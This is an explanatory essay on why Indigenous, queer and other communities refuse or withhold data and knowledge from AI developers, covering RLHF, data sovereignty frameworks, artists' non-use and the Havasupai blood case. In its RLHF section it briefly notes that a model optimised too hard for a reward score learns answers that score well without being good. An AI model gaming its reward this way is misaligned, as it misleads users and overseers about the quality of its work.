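# When communities refuse to share data or tactics with AI developers

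## What AI developers ask communities for, and why some refuse

People supply most of what an AI system learns from, including writing, recorded speech, photographs and opinions about the system's output. Developers, meaning the companies, agencies and research teams that build or train AI systems, often want this material from particular communities, such as speakers of a minority language or transgender people. Some communities refuse because of who is asking or how the developer plans to use the material.

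In a small case from Australia, Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell, who study how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people encounter AI, showed participants an AI-made picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear. They asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example for reconnecting to culture. Carlson and Worrell (2026) report in *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* that participants reacted bluntly and wanted to know whom this Elder would speak for and answer to. The researchers explain that people trust Elders because of relationships and responsibilities kept up over many years, which software lacks.

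The question was hypothetical, but a real AI Elder would require a lot from the community: stories and recordings to build it, more recordings to check it, people to judge its answers, and some account of how others used or avoided it.

### Four kinds of request

Training data is the material a model learns from. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in Māori, according to Context, the news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Developers often collect such material online without asking anyone.

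Test data shows how well a finished model works, and for whom. A developer needs much less of it than training data, but even a little can be hard to get for a small group. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers affiliated with Meta's AI research lab, discusses an earlier comparison of speech models on speakers labelled "male", "female" or "other" for gender. None of the models worked best for the "other" group, but that group had only 8 to 86 speakers, depending on the language. Suppose a model gets 10% of words wrong for seven speakers and 40% wrong for an eighth. The average error is then almost 14%, and one person accounts for nearly all of the apparent gap between this group and the others. In a group of 86, the same person would barely change the average.

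Preference feedback is people's ratings or comparisons of AI outputs. A rater might see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.

Developers also want to know what people use a system for, what they withhold from it and what they have worked out about it. Some of this knowledge concerns tactics, the ways people avoid, mislead or work around a system that watches, sorts or moderates them. Sheppard and colleagues cite findings that moderation software flags queer ways of speaking as toxic more often than other speech. If a group of drag performers respelled certain words to get past such a filter, a developer who learned the respellings could correct the filter so that it stopped flagging the performers, or train it to flag the new spellings too.

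### How a model learns from examples and from ratings

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train a language model, the developer's software has it predict the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text, then compares the prediction with the actual text. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Training a speech recogniser follows the same principle, but each example is typically a recording with its transcript.

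After its first long round of training on text, a language model can continue a sentence but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". One model with only the first round of training names George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain and scraps of unrelated web pages. A model with the later training names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

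Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of those later stages. Lambert describes it in three steps. First, the developer starts with a model that can already follow a user's question. Next, the developer collects people's preferences and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

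The middle step is where people's judgments come in. A standard way to turn comparisons into scores assumes that, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A warm answer acknowledges the stress before offering advice, while a blunt one tells them to practise and stop overthinking. If the reward model scores the warm answer 2 and the blunt answer 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the warm one. When a rater prefers the warm answer, training pushes the two scores further apart. If most raters preferred the blunt answer, it would eventually score higher.

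The formula has no term for who made the comparisons. If people who like bluntness never rate anything, the reward model learns everyone else's preferences, and the assistant then applies them to all its users. Lambert also calls the score a proxy at best. A model optimised too heavily for it can learn to give answers that score well without being good, so developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. In this later training, developers now supplement RLHF with tasks that have checkable answers and with ratings from other AI systems.

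Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with the intentions, interests or values of the people it should serve, and preference feedback is one of the main tools for it. So a community may hear a request for feedback as an offer to make the system suit it better in return for its help. The offer may be sincere, but whether the community should believe it depends partly on what else the developer can do with the feedback afterwards.

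### Why sharing is hard to undo

A family that lends an archive a box of tapes can ask for them back, but anyone who receives a digital file can copy it, and returning one copy doesn't remove the others.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project, describes how Meta used recordings of people reading scripture to build text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada. Meta took the recordings from the website of Faith Comes By Hearing, a publisher of audio Bibles, apparently against the publisher's terms. The speakers did not know and had not agreed. Meta then released the models. Pine points out that large companies often do this under open licences, which let anyone build on language data that the first company took without proper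 consent. Later users may have other purposes for it. Some communities fear that someone will impersonate their members, including members who have died.

When museums and libraries put their holdings online, AI developers can collect the records. A research project at UNSW (2025), a university in Sydney, is studying how AI developers extract digital records of First Nations heritage from open collections, and how the records lose their context and the protocols attached to them in the process.

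Most speech collections record the speaker's gender, which may put queer speakers at risk. This reveals little about most people, but for a nonbinary person, Sheppard and colleagues observe, it amounts to coming out to everyone who obtains the file. An accurate label can also become wrong as a person's voice or identity changes. They also mention past misuse, including attempts to build "gaydar" software and the use of location data to target trans healthcare facilities. They want projects to decide in advance how contributors can revoke their recordings, and they point to Databrary, a repository of videos of children's behaviour, which admits only researchers who have ethics training and belong to an institution with an ethics board. In a project called StammerTalk, by contrast, people who stutter argued for publishing the recordings they had helped to make.

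Revoking a file stops its use in the next round of training but does not change existing models. During training, a recording shifts a great many of a model's parameters by a tiny amount, and every later example shifts them again from their new values. Subtracting the recording's effect exactly would require knowing how all the later steps would have gone without it. The sure method is to retrain the model from a point before the recording was used, and training a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Researchers have developed cheaper approximations, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to verify that they have removed the recording's entire effect. None of them affects copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

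This limits what communities can achieve by getting data back. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that the technologist Amber Craig is working with others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in New Zealand, on how to repatriate data about their land and water and host it on their own land. Repatriation would give them a copy they control, but it would not remove the data from anyone else's servers. Craig also argues for keeping new data at home on economic grounds, because the value goes offshore and companies then sell Māori people's own knowledge and genealogy back to them. Some groups have acted on similar reasoning before any data left, including the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, which would not sell its recordings.

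### How widespread the distrust is

Reasons for refusing are easy to find. Numbers are much harder, and most of the recent research measures something next door to refusal.

The AI Elder question came from a project with a small sample. Its report of initial findings, *Relational Futures* (Carlson and Worrell), draws on an online survey with 36 respondents and on yarning circles, an Indigenous form of group conversation, with 22 participants. It describes limited trust in AI and, in many cases, a clear willingness to refuse to use it. But *Been briefed* (elliottbledsoe.wtf, 2026), a briefing on the report, says that participants' use of AI was high even though their confidence in it was mixed, and that they did not reject the technology outright. One participant's biggest concern was being left behind. Conversations like these are good evidence of what people object to and of how someone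 can be wary of AI and still use it. They can't show how common these views are in a population of close to a million, and someone unwilling to use a chatbot might still be willing to supply data for one.

*Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is further removed from individual decisions because it counts texts. The team gathered 28 articles, opinion pieces and policy papers, along with 91 research papers, and coded the remedies each proposed for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Of the 28 public pieces, six recommended resisting generative AI, six wider access to it, thirteen regulation, and twelve reform of how developers build it. Of the research papers, 3 recommended resistance and 78 reform. The team found the public pieces by keyword, so "6 of 28" does not estimate the share of Black Americans, or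 even of the press, that favors resistance. They also caution that media discourse does not straightforwardly represent Black communities' own views. Only 14 of the 91 research papers involved Black communities in the research, and in each case people outside those communities kept control of the process, which is a plausible source of distrust.

The results differ when researchers ask individuals. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a US survey that combined a nationally representative sample with extra recruitment of trans, nonbinary, disabled and racial-minority people, for a total of 742 according to UMSI's press release, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025). Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes, and trans and disabled participants were also significantly more negative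 than others. Black participants were more positive than white ones, which Haimson reads as possible pragmatism or hope rather than as a sign that AI serves them well. However, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) calls race an inconsistent predictor and cites a survey in which Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI system over a human provider. Haimson's survey is the strongest evidence here for differences between groups, but it asked about general attitudes, such as whether people saw AI as a good thing, expected to use it in future, and thought it would improve their life or job. Someone could answer yes to all of these questions and still refuse to share data such as a recording of their voice.

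Interviews give some of trans people's reasons for distrusting AI companies. For *Speaking from Experience*, Rincón, Keyes and Cath (2021) interviewed trans and nonbinary users of voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, who raised concerns about privacy, safety and the companies' motives. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find conventional voice AI overlooks trans and nonbinary users*, the researchers found their 15 interviewees through LGBTQ+ community centres and Facebook groups in two cities. Eleven said that the assistants were not designed for them. All 15 used the assistants, so the study did not include people who refused to have one at home. According to The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*, Haimson's team was studying trans people's views of augmented reality when participants repeatedly expressed scepticism about AI without being asked.

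*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a newer survey of 60 LGBTQ+ people, suggests that people may use AI often without feeling positive about it. Among transgender respondents, 33.3% felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of the other respondents, yet 61.9% of the transgender respondents used one at least daily. These percentages imply that about 21 respondents were transgender. Even if they were a random sample, the true share with positive feelings could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 55%.

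Queer artists come closer to refusing to share data itself, as the title of *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) shows. The paper draws on interviews with 15 of them. The recruitment notice invited both positive and negative attitudes, but those who replied leaned negative, averaging 2.13 on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 5 (strongly like). The paper does not claim that they represent queer artists in general.

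Measuring how common refusal is would require a record of how many people a developer asked, how many declined, and why, and none of these studies kept one. A questionnaire would struggle to measure it because it is itself a request for information, and the people most determined to refuse such requests from researchers and companies are probably the most likely to ignore it. Statisticians call the resulting error nonresponse bias. A survey that found almost no refusers might have reached a trusting community, or a distrustful one where most people ignored it.

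## What counts as refusal

A developer that asks a community for recordings and hears nothing back can't tell from the silence whether anyone refused. The members may have met and decided against it, or the email may have gone to an address nobody checks. Withholding covers both cases, since it means not supplying data or knowledge that one could supply, whatever the reason. Refusal is narrower. A person or group refuses when four things are true:

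- Somebody treats them as a source of data, feedback or knowledge.
- They could supply what that collector wants.
- They decline on purpose.
- They decline because of who the collector is or what the collector will use the material for.

Most scholars of refusal use the word more broadly, often for any way of saying no to an institution.

### What looks like refusal

People can refuse to be a source of data even if nobody has asked them for it. If a developer copies the pictures on an artist's website, the artist can refuse by taking them down. But a community whose data nobody wants has nothing to refuse. In *Informed Refusal*, a study of people who turn down medical research and technology, Benjamin (2016) observes that people can only refuse what they are offered, and that institutions offer nothing to people they neglect altogether. The same community can also get both neglect and unwanted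 attention. Its radio broadcasts might be in several companies' training data even though no speech recogniser understands its members.

Someone who never presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answers has usually not thought about it, which is indifference.

An opt-out is a procedure that a data collector offers to individuals. People can use it to refuse, but they can also click "reject all" just to clear a banner, and some people who object have no opt-out to use. *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (Zong, 2024) gives the example of face scans at US airports. Citizens may decline the scan, but airlines typically don't tell them this, and those who decline go through a slower private screening. Non-citizens can't decline. Nobody could tell from a low opt-out rate there how many travellers object.

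Boycotters stop buying or using something to deprive a company of money or attention, and any loss of data may be a side effect. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, put boycotts in the same category as data strikes, which are coordinated withdrawals of data. They collected 96 documented cases of people responding to algorithmic harm "from below", meaning without control over the system, and sorted 169 responses into nine types. They class three of the types as refusing legitimate engagement: impairing a system, depriving it of input, and confusing it with false or unexpected input. Their examples include pedestrians in Arizona who slashed the tyres of self-driving cars, Facebook users who logged out for a week, and workers who left Sama, a contractor that moderated content for Facebook, over pay, conditions and their mental health.

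That grouping suits a study of how people gain power over algorithms, but it is too broad to define data refusal. It includes slashing a tyre, which is sabotage. The Sama workers withdrew their labour over the job's effects on them rather than Facebook's use of their decisions. Logging out was a refusal only for users who meant to keep their data from the company, and others may have wanted to reduce its advertising revenue. People who practise obfuscation do supply data, but they falsify it to confuse the system.

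Silence counts as refusal only if people are free to share the material as well as able to. A moderator whose contract forbids her to describe her work isn't refusing the researcher who asks about it, because her employer made the decision.

It is harder to say what counts as refusal when collecting the data is itself dangerous. Some immigrants give up Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, because they fear that immigration officers will see their records. They are refusing, since they withhold data because of how it might be used, but they lose health coverage by doing so, and most refusers never face such a loss. Sometimes the consequences of refusing are so severe that other people have to object instead. In a British case of genetic ancestry testing, asylum seekers risked deportation if they refused, and Benjamin found only "second-hand refusals" from people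 speaking on their behalf.

### Limits on what researchers may know

Much of the writing on refusal goes back to a dispute in Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk reserve near Montreal. For about a century, Canadian law took Indian status away from women who married non-Indian men. Canada restored the women's status in the 1980s but let each reserve decide whom to admit locally. Kahnawà:ke's own code required 50% "blood quantum", a measure of Indigenous ancestry. In *On Ethnographic Refusal*, Simpson (2007), an anthropologist who belongs to the community, recalls that nearly everyone there both attacked and defended the code, sometimes at once.

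A man interviewed by an anthropologist kept saying that "no one seems to know". She knew his situation, as did everyone else, and took this to mean that they should drop the subject. She didn't press him, and she doesn't tell her readers what the situation was. Tuck and Yang, in *R-Words*, a chapter on refusing research, find three refusals in this exchange. The man declined to explain, the anthropologist declined to write it down, and the community behind both refusals insists on its own sovereignty.

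Simpson describes her method as a calculation of "what you need to know and what I refuse to write in". She left out material that would neither support Mohawk sovereignty nor complicate anthropologists' oversimplified picture of the Iroquois, the confederacy to which the Mohawk belong.

Simpson's later essay *Consent's Revenge* separates refusal from resistance. People who resist a government still treat it as the authority that decides what matters, whereas the people of Kahnawà:ke deny that it has authority over them. They refuse to vote or pay taxes because doing so would move them into someone else's citizenship. They also remind border officers whose land it is, and wait longer as a result. With data, resistance would mean demanding better terms from a developer, and refusal in this sense would mean denying that the developer is entitled to the data on any terms. Simpson also practices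 refusal in her own writing, describing at length how the law constrained her community but leaving out "the internal story of their struggle".

Tuck and Yang base a more general argument on three axioms about social research. One is that researchers invite marginalised people to speak, but only about their pain. They think such research assumes that change happens when a community documents its injuries, the evidence persuades an outside authority, and help follows. In their experience, the help rarely arrives, and the community is left with a public portrayal of itself as broken.

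Another axiom is that universities don't deserve some forms of knowledge. Academics build careers on other people's stories, and a consent form lets one person sign away a story that belongs to many. The remaining axiom is that research may not be the intervention a problem needs. A study is of little use for convincing people who are closed to its message or confirming what a community already knows, and a letter or a billboard might do more. Similarly, a developer that has received years of complaints about a faulty moderation filter has little need for a new dataset showing that the filter is faulty.

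Refusal has been described as "not just a 'no'", because it can also redirect attention. For example, the artist Ken Gonzales-Day removed the victims and the ropes from old photographs of lynchings in California and the Southwest. Viewers see the crowd that came to watch, and the victims are not put on display again.

Tuck and Yang also state flatly that social science knowledge is settler colonial knowledge, the knowledge of people who took the land and stayed. Their cases support the narrower claim that particular researchers abused particular communities and that the usual safeguards didn't prevent it. Some of the communities with the best grounds for complaint have since asked for a larger part in research.

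### Refusal as the counterpart of consent

Under informed consent rules, a researcher explains a study and the participant gives permission. Benjamin calls withholding that permission informed refusal, and wants institutions to provide for it so that vulnerable people don't have to challenge a doctor or an official alone.

One of her cases is a family at a US clinic for sickle cell disease. Sethe Hart was raising her 15-year-old granddaughter, Destiny. Hart said that staff proposed a study at every appointment and that she refused every time. When a specialist recommended an inhaler, she had Destiny walk every day instead, and predicted that the clinic would credit the inhaler with any improvement. Hart refused because she had seen other children's health decline and blamed the procedures they had undergone. She did not object to taxpayers' money funding research on a cure.

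The researchers lost a participant because of her open refusals. Her hidden refusal could do more damage to their knowledge, because if Destiny's breathing improved, the clinic would wrongly record that the inhaler had worked.

Clinic staff worried about patients' "trust" and "compliance". Benjamin asks how trustworthy the institution is, rather than accepting distrust as a ready-made explanation. The Havasupai, a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, had clear reason to distrust Arizona State University. Members gave blood to the university for diabetes research, and a researcher there also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins. More than two dozen publications drew on the samples. The tribe won a settlement, and a delegation in white lab coats went to the laboratory, singing and crying, to collect their relatives' blood.

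A community can also object to research that followed the consent rules. In 2010 *Nature* published the genomes of four Khoisan people from southern Africa and of Archbishop Desmond Tutu. Every participant had consented in writing or on video, and three ethics boards had approved the work. At a public meeting in Namibia, a member of the San community asked why the researchers had bypassed the community's councils. Individual consent could not resolve this objection, because it concerned the community's collective authority. When council members later met a different group of researchers, several asked whether San people could train at the university and contribute to genomics themselves. Benjamin warns against reading such episodes as hostility to science and against treating refusal as good in itself.

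### Comparing ways to refuse a dataset

In *Data Refusal From Below*, Zong and Matias propose comparing refusals on four facets: autonomy (whether the act serves individual or collective interests), time (whether it reacts to harm or prevents it), power (how much change it makes possible), and cost (the burden on refusers, and whether they can reduce or share it).

Zong applies these to Diversity in Faces, a collection of roughly a million photographs that IBM released in January 2019 for training facial recognition. IBM took the photographs from a research dataset of 100 million images that Yahoo had gathered from Flickr, the photo-sharing site it then owned. Flickr users had posted them under licences that allowed reuse, but many of the people pictured did not know they were in it. IBM promised to delete photographs on request, but it would not tell people whether they were in the collection,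 and they had to send it an exact copy of each image. In Illinois, people filed a class action seeking $5,000 for each person affected. Activists also campaigned against any government use of facial recognition, and in 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own agencies from using it.

In terms of autonomy, a deletion request is individual, so it can't settle whether to delete a group photograph when the people in it disagree. The lawsuit and the ban were collective, and the ban also protected people who appeared in no dataset.

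The request and the lawsuit both came after IBM had released the pictures and other companies had copies, while the ban was meant to prevent future harm.

The larger difference is that a deletion request has less power than the lawsuit or the ban. It leaves IBM's business as it was, and it may backfire. If people of colour are the most likely to withdraw, the system could become less accurate on their faces while the police go on using it. If they stay in, they help to improve a tool for watching them. The lawsuit was meant to make collecting data without consent expensive, and the ban took away a customer.

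Zong rates the opt-out as taking little effort and the ban as taking a lot, since a ban requires years of work by activists, lawyers and legislators. Filling in an opt-out form is easy, but finding a precise copy of every photograph a stranger ever took of you is close to impossible, as Zong acknowledges. With a ban, a small number of campaigners do the work and every resident benefits.

Only the deletion request is a refusal in the narrower sense of declining to supply data, and it came late. The lawsuit and the ban were ways to make someone else respect a refusal or to change the rules for everyone. The comparison also can't show what worked. By the time IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop developing facial recognition, it had faced a lawsuit, city bans and public anger, any of which could have influenced the decision.

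### Refusing or silenced?

In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), the philosopher Kristie Dotson describes "testimonial smothering", in which a speaker cuts her own testimony down to what her audience has shown it can understand.

Three conditions have to hold. First, the content is risky, because a listener who misunderstands it could do harm. For example, a Black woman may keep quiet about domestic violence if she expects her account to feed a stereotype of violent Black men. Second, the audience has shown the speaker that it can't understand the content. Third, its failure to understand comes, or seems to come, from pernicious ignorance, meaning a predictable gap in understanding that harms someone in the situation.

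Dotson takes one example from the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin. A white woman in a public library asked Harvin what she was working on, and Harvin said she was researching how to raise Black sons in American society. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons, in a tone that suggested Harvin was making something out of nothing. Harvin politely pretended to be short of time and left the conversation.

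She looks like a refuser, since a stranger treated her as a source and she deliberately ended the conversation because of who was asking. She could have said the words, but it is doubtful that she could have supplied the knowledge, because the stranger had just shown that she wouldn't take it in. Dotson describes smothering as a coerced silence for which the audience is at fault.

A useful test for refusal is whether the speaker would want this listener to have the knowledge if the listener could understand it. The title of Harvin's article, "Conversations I Can't Have", suggests that she would. The man in Kahnawà:ke declined even though his listener understood him completely, so the listener's ignorance can't explain his silence.

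Simpson's own omissions are harder to classify. Outside readers might well misuse the details she left out, through the kind of ignorance Dotson describes. Yet Simpson calls the omissions deliberate and wilful, and she wrote at length on her own terms. An audience's ignorance can limit what a person may safely say and still leave her some choice. Smothering and refusal therefore overlap, and Simpson's omissions are plausibly both.

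A developer can mistake a communication problem for a refusal. Suppose a transgender tester stops explaining why a chatbot's answers are hurtful because the staff's questions showed that they didn't understand. If the developer records this as a refusal and leaves her alone, it loses someone who wanted to be heard. A developer can also make the opposite mistake, treating a firm refusal as a communication problem and continuing to send friendlier invitations to people who have already said no.

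### Artists who keep their work from AI

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* describes much of what 15 queer artists did about generative AI as refusal or resistance, so their actions are a good test of the definition.

One artist, who makes garments, ceramics and prints, no longer puts any art online and shows it only in person. The artist doesn't want a fast-fashion brand to steal it or an AI developer to cut it up for other purposes, and wouldn't trust an opt-out, because no one can be certain that a company respects it. This meets every condition for refusal, since developers do collect such images, the artist could post them, and the decision was deliberate and concerned how the images would be used. It also limits how many people can see the work, though the artist wants it to be seen.

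Another participant had seen fan-fiction writers put "do not scrape" requests at the top of their stories, but doubted they would stop anyone. These requests are clear refusals, but they may not change the training data, because the stories stay online where a developer can copy them.

Refusing to use AI tools is different from refusing to share data or tactics with their developers. One illustrator boycotted the tools because developers had built the models on people's work without consent. Using such a tool does supply it with prompts, but she wasn't trying to keep prompts from the developer. Eight of the 15 said they never used generative AI, but one of those eight felt neutral about it, so non-use alone is poor evidence of an objection.

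The same act may or may not count as refusal, depending on the motive. Some artists use data poisoning, which means altering their images to spoil a model trained on them. One participant thought most people did this to stop developers from using the images, but he was excited that a spoiled model might produce something unexpected.

Several participants' objections depended on the terms. One considered a model trained on a consensual dataset more ethical. Another agreed but still worried that people would use it to make derogatory pictures, an objection to the model's use that the artists' consent wouldn't resolve.

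*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* calls non-use a form of collective resistance. The interviews give stronger evidence that it is resistance than that it is collective. Participants avoided AI out of solidarity with other artists, and people in their communities call out those who pass off AI images as their own. But the paper reports no joint decision among the 15 participants to withhold art, and they have no council that could decide for them. Tuck and Yang's caution against carrying Indigenous ideas of sovereignty into other settings applies here.

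### Telling refusal from other silences

A sceptic could say that no behaviour would count against the theory if protest is resistance, silence is refusal, and "no one seems to know" means that everyone knows. The reading of the Kahnawà:ke interview depends on what the interviewer already knew, and since she won't publish that knowledge, her readers have to take her word for it.

Before "ethnographic refusal" took on its present meaning, Ortner (1995) used the phrase in *Resistance and the problem of ethnographic refusal* to describe a failing of scholars. She argued that many of the most influential studies of resistance lacked an ethnographic perspective, the close knowledge of people's lives that fieldwork provides. Without that knowledge, scholars can easily read their own motives into other people's silence.

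Reasons and coordination leave evidence, which answers much of this objection. Saying that a group refused means claiming that its members acted on purpose and for a certain kind of reason, and that claim can turn out to be false. Hart explained her reasons at home to a sociologist who had come to know the family. A San leader explained his complaint in a letter to the editor of *Nature*. Groups that act together may keep minutes or publish their rules, and their contributions may drop suddenly just after someone calls for members to contribute less.

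Researchers can also test for refusal by observing behaviour, without asking people to explain themselves. Suppose 1,000 speakers of a language receive the same request for a recording, with a random half getting it from a technology company and the rest from a local radio station. If 60% agree for the station and 30% for the company, then at least about 30% of the speakers would record for the station but not for the company. People who couldn't be bothered would have ignored a request from either. The gap would be good evidence that the collector matters, provided the company's message didn't look like spam, but it would not show who the refusers are or what they object to.

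Both methods will miss some refusals. An asylum seeker who risks deportation by refusing, for instance, has good reason to leave no record. It is safer to call silence "withholding" until there is some evidence of the reason for it. This will undercount refusals, probably most among people who would be in danger if they explained themselves.

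## Who has authority over data about a people

A person can refuse to give her own blood or recordings, but much of the data developers want describes more than one person. The San complaint about the genome study only makes sense if a people can have a say over data that individual members are willing to give.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge. In *Indigenous data sovereignty*, Kukutai (2023) contrasts this claim with campaigns for data justice, which tend to focus on individual rights. Māori data principles put collective rights above individual ones in some contexts. Kukutai gives DNA, the data of tribal nations, and traditional knowledge as examples of data with a clear collective side.

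### OCAP, CARE and the UN Declaration

The oldest of the current frameworks comes from Canada, where a committee overseeing a health survey of First Nations and Inuit drew up the OCAP principles in 1998. First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains the four letters:

- Ownership: a community owns its information collectively, as an individual owns personal information.
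- Control: a community may seek control over every stage of research that affects it.
- Access: a community must be able to get data about itself, whoever holds them.
- Possession: a community has physical control of the data.

The committee started with ownership, control and access, and soon added possession, the most practical of the four. A community that holds the only copy of its recordings doesn't need a court to keep a developer away from them. The Centre describes OCAP as specific to First Nations, rather than to Indigenous peoples in general, and leaves each First Nation to interpret it.

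The CARE principles are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere and were a response to an earlier set called FAIR, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. If an archive holds 200 hours of elders' stories, a librarian can make them FAIR by giving the collection a permanent identifier, describing it in a public catalogue, converting the audio to a standard format and attaching a clear licence. The librarian can do all this without asking the elders' community, and it helps a company training a speech recogniser as much as a linguist.

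Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, describe how a 2018 workshop in Botswana drafted the missing principles, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics (CARE). Under these principles, the archive would have to ensure that reuse benefits the people the stories came from, let them set the rules for it, help them build the skills to use the data themselves, and leave it to them to judge the harms and benefits.

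Carroll and colleagues present the FAIR and CARE principles as complementary, and often they are. FAIR data can require a login, so an archive could publish a recording's catalogue entry but restrict access to the audio. For some knowledge, though, even a catalogue entry reveals too much. If the archive publishes one against the community's wishes, the community's "authority to control" is only a right to be consulted.

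The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, sets a standard of free, prior and informed consent. To meet it, a people must be free from coercion, be asked before the work starts, and know what the work involves. For data, Kukutai says this includes later uses by humans and machines. The Declaration requires this consent for acts such as relocating a people or storing hazardous materials on its land. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have the right to control their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and genetic resources, but the article does not mention consent. Requiring consent for a dataset therefore goes beyond the text, but only slightly, because people who can't refuse a use of something have little control over it.

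In an opinion piece published by the United Nations (2026) in its magazine *UN Chronicle*, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University extend the standard to AI. They want consent at every stage, from design to revision, and Indigenous people on the bodies that set standards and audit systems. They also want developers to accept that some knowledge should never be digitised. These are their own views, not UN policy. Consent at every stage would be hard to honour in full, because withdrawing consent rarely changes an existing model.

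### Which rules bind, and where

None of these documents binds a developer by itself. The Declaration is not a treaty. CARE binds an archive or researcher only if an institution or funder requires it. The First Nations Information Governance Centre says OCAP exists largely because Western law has no concept of a community's rights in its information.

Canada has an act for implementing the Declaration, and Kukutai notes that First Nations can use it to hold the federal government to account over data. The act puts duties on the government rather than on companies. New Zealand has a detailed model for how public agencies should govern Māori data, but no law requires agencies to follow it, and Kukutai reported in 2023 that they had not yet fully implemented it.

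Indigenous governments also make their own laws, which bind outsiders mainly on Indigenous land. The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board, for example, applies a code that sets conditions for health research within the Nation's territory. The Nation can stop a researcher from drawing blood there, but has much less power over what a laboratory in another state does with blood it already has. To control that use, it needs a contract, such as a data-sharing agreement, which binds whoever signs it, wherever they are. The licence Te Hiku Media wrote for its Māori recordings works the same way.

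There is still little law on AI itself. University of Oklahoma's *AI in a Tribal Context* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, no tribal nation in the United States was believed to have passed a law regulating AI. The Cherokee Nation had adopted a policy that August. According to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy*, it covers the Nation's own departments and requires the backing of fluent speakers for any use of AI with the Cherokee language. The policy does not bind a California company that trains a model on Cherokee text. In Canada, a resolution in the Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits AI with breakthroughs in cultural preservation but notes that outside companies have begun to take a commercial interest in First Nations' cultural and scientific property. The bill in the Navajo Nation Council's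 *An Action Relating to the Naabik’íyáti’ Committee* (2026), posted in July 2026, proposed adopting an AI policy statement and creating a working group on AI. The committee has since approved both.

### What happened to the Havasupai's blood

The best-known example used to argue for collective authority is the Havasupai case, in which Arizona State University used blood from a diabetes study for other research. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), it began in 1989, when a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but she almost immediately applied for a grant to study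 it.

Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers drew blood from more than 200 people. They soon concluded that the diabetes was spreading too fast for genes to explain it. Researchers at the university and elsewhere kept using the samples for at least four dissertations and for papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia.

According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, the tribal council authorised a study of diabetes, but the consent forms covered the broader category of "behavioral/medical disorders". That wording arguably covers research on schizophrenia, but it does not cover research on ancient migration. Accounts also differ on who signed. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* says that all of the roughly 400 donors signed, whereas *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* says that the researchers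 did not obtain written informed consent. Both papers say that the donors thought they were giving blood for diabetes research.

In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's defence of a dissertation based on the samples. She asked how he had got the donors' permission and received no clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation. The order was a lawful use of the tribe's authority, but it couldn't stop the research because the blood was in freezers elsewhere, outside the tribe's possession in OCAP's sense.

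The tribe then sued for $50 million, and Tilousi and 51 other members sued separately for $10 million. The tribe sued both on its own behalf and as *parens patriae*, a government protecting its people. A federal court dismissed the *parens patriae* claims but let the tribe pursue its own claims, such as fraud and breach of fiduciary duty. A state judge later threw out both lawsuits because the letters announcing them didn't include facts supporting the sums demanded. The Court of Appeals revived them in 2008, and the parties settled in April 2010.

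Arizona's university system paid $700,000 to 41 members of the Havasupai Tribe, or about $17,000 each if split equally, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). The joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood, scholarships, and a joint effort to find money for a clinic and a high school. The case is strong evidence of a wrong, but it set no precedent for a collective right because no court decided whether the researchers had needed the tribe's consent.

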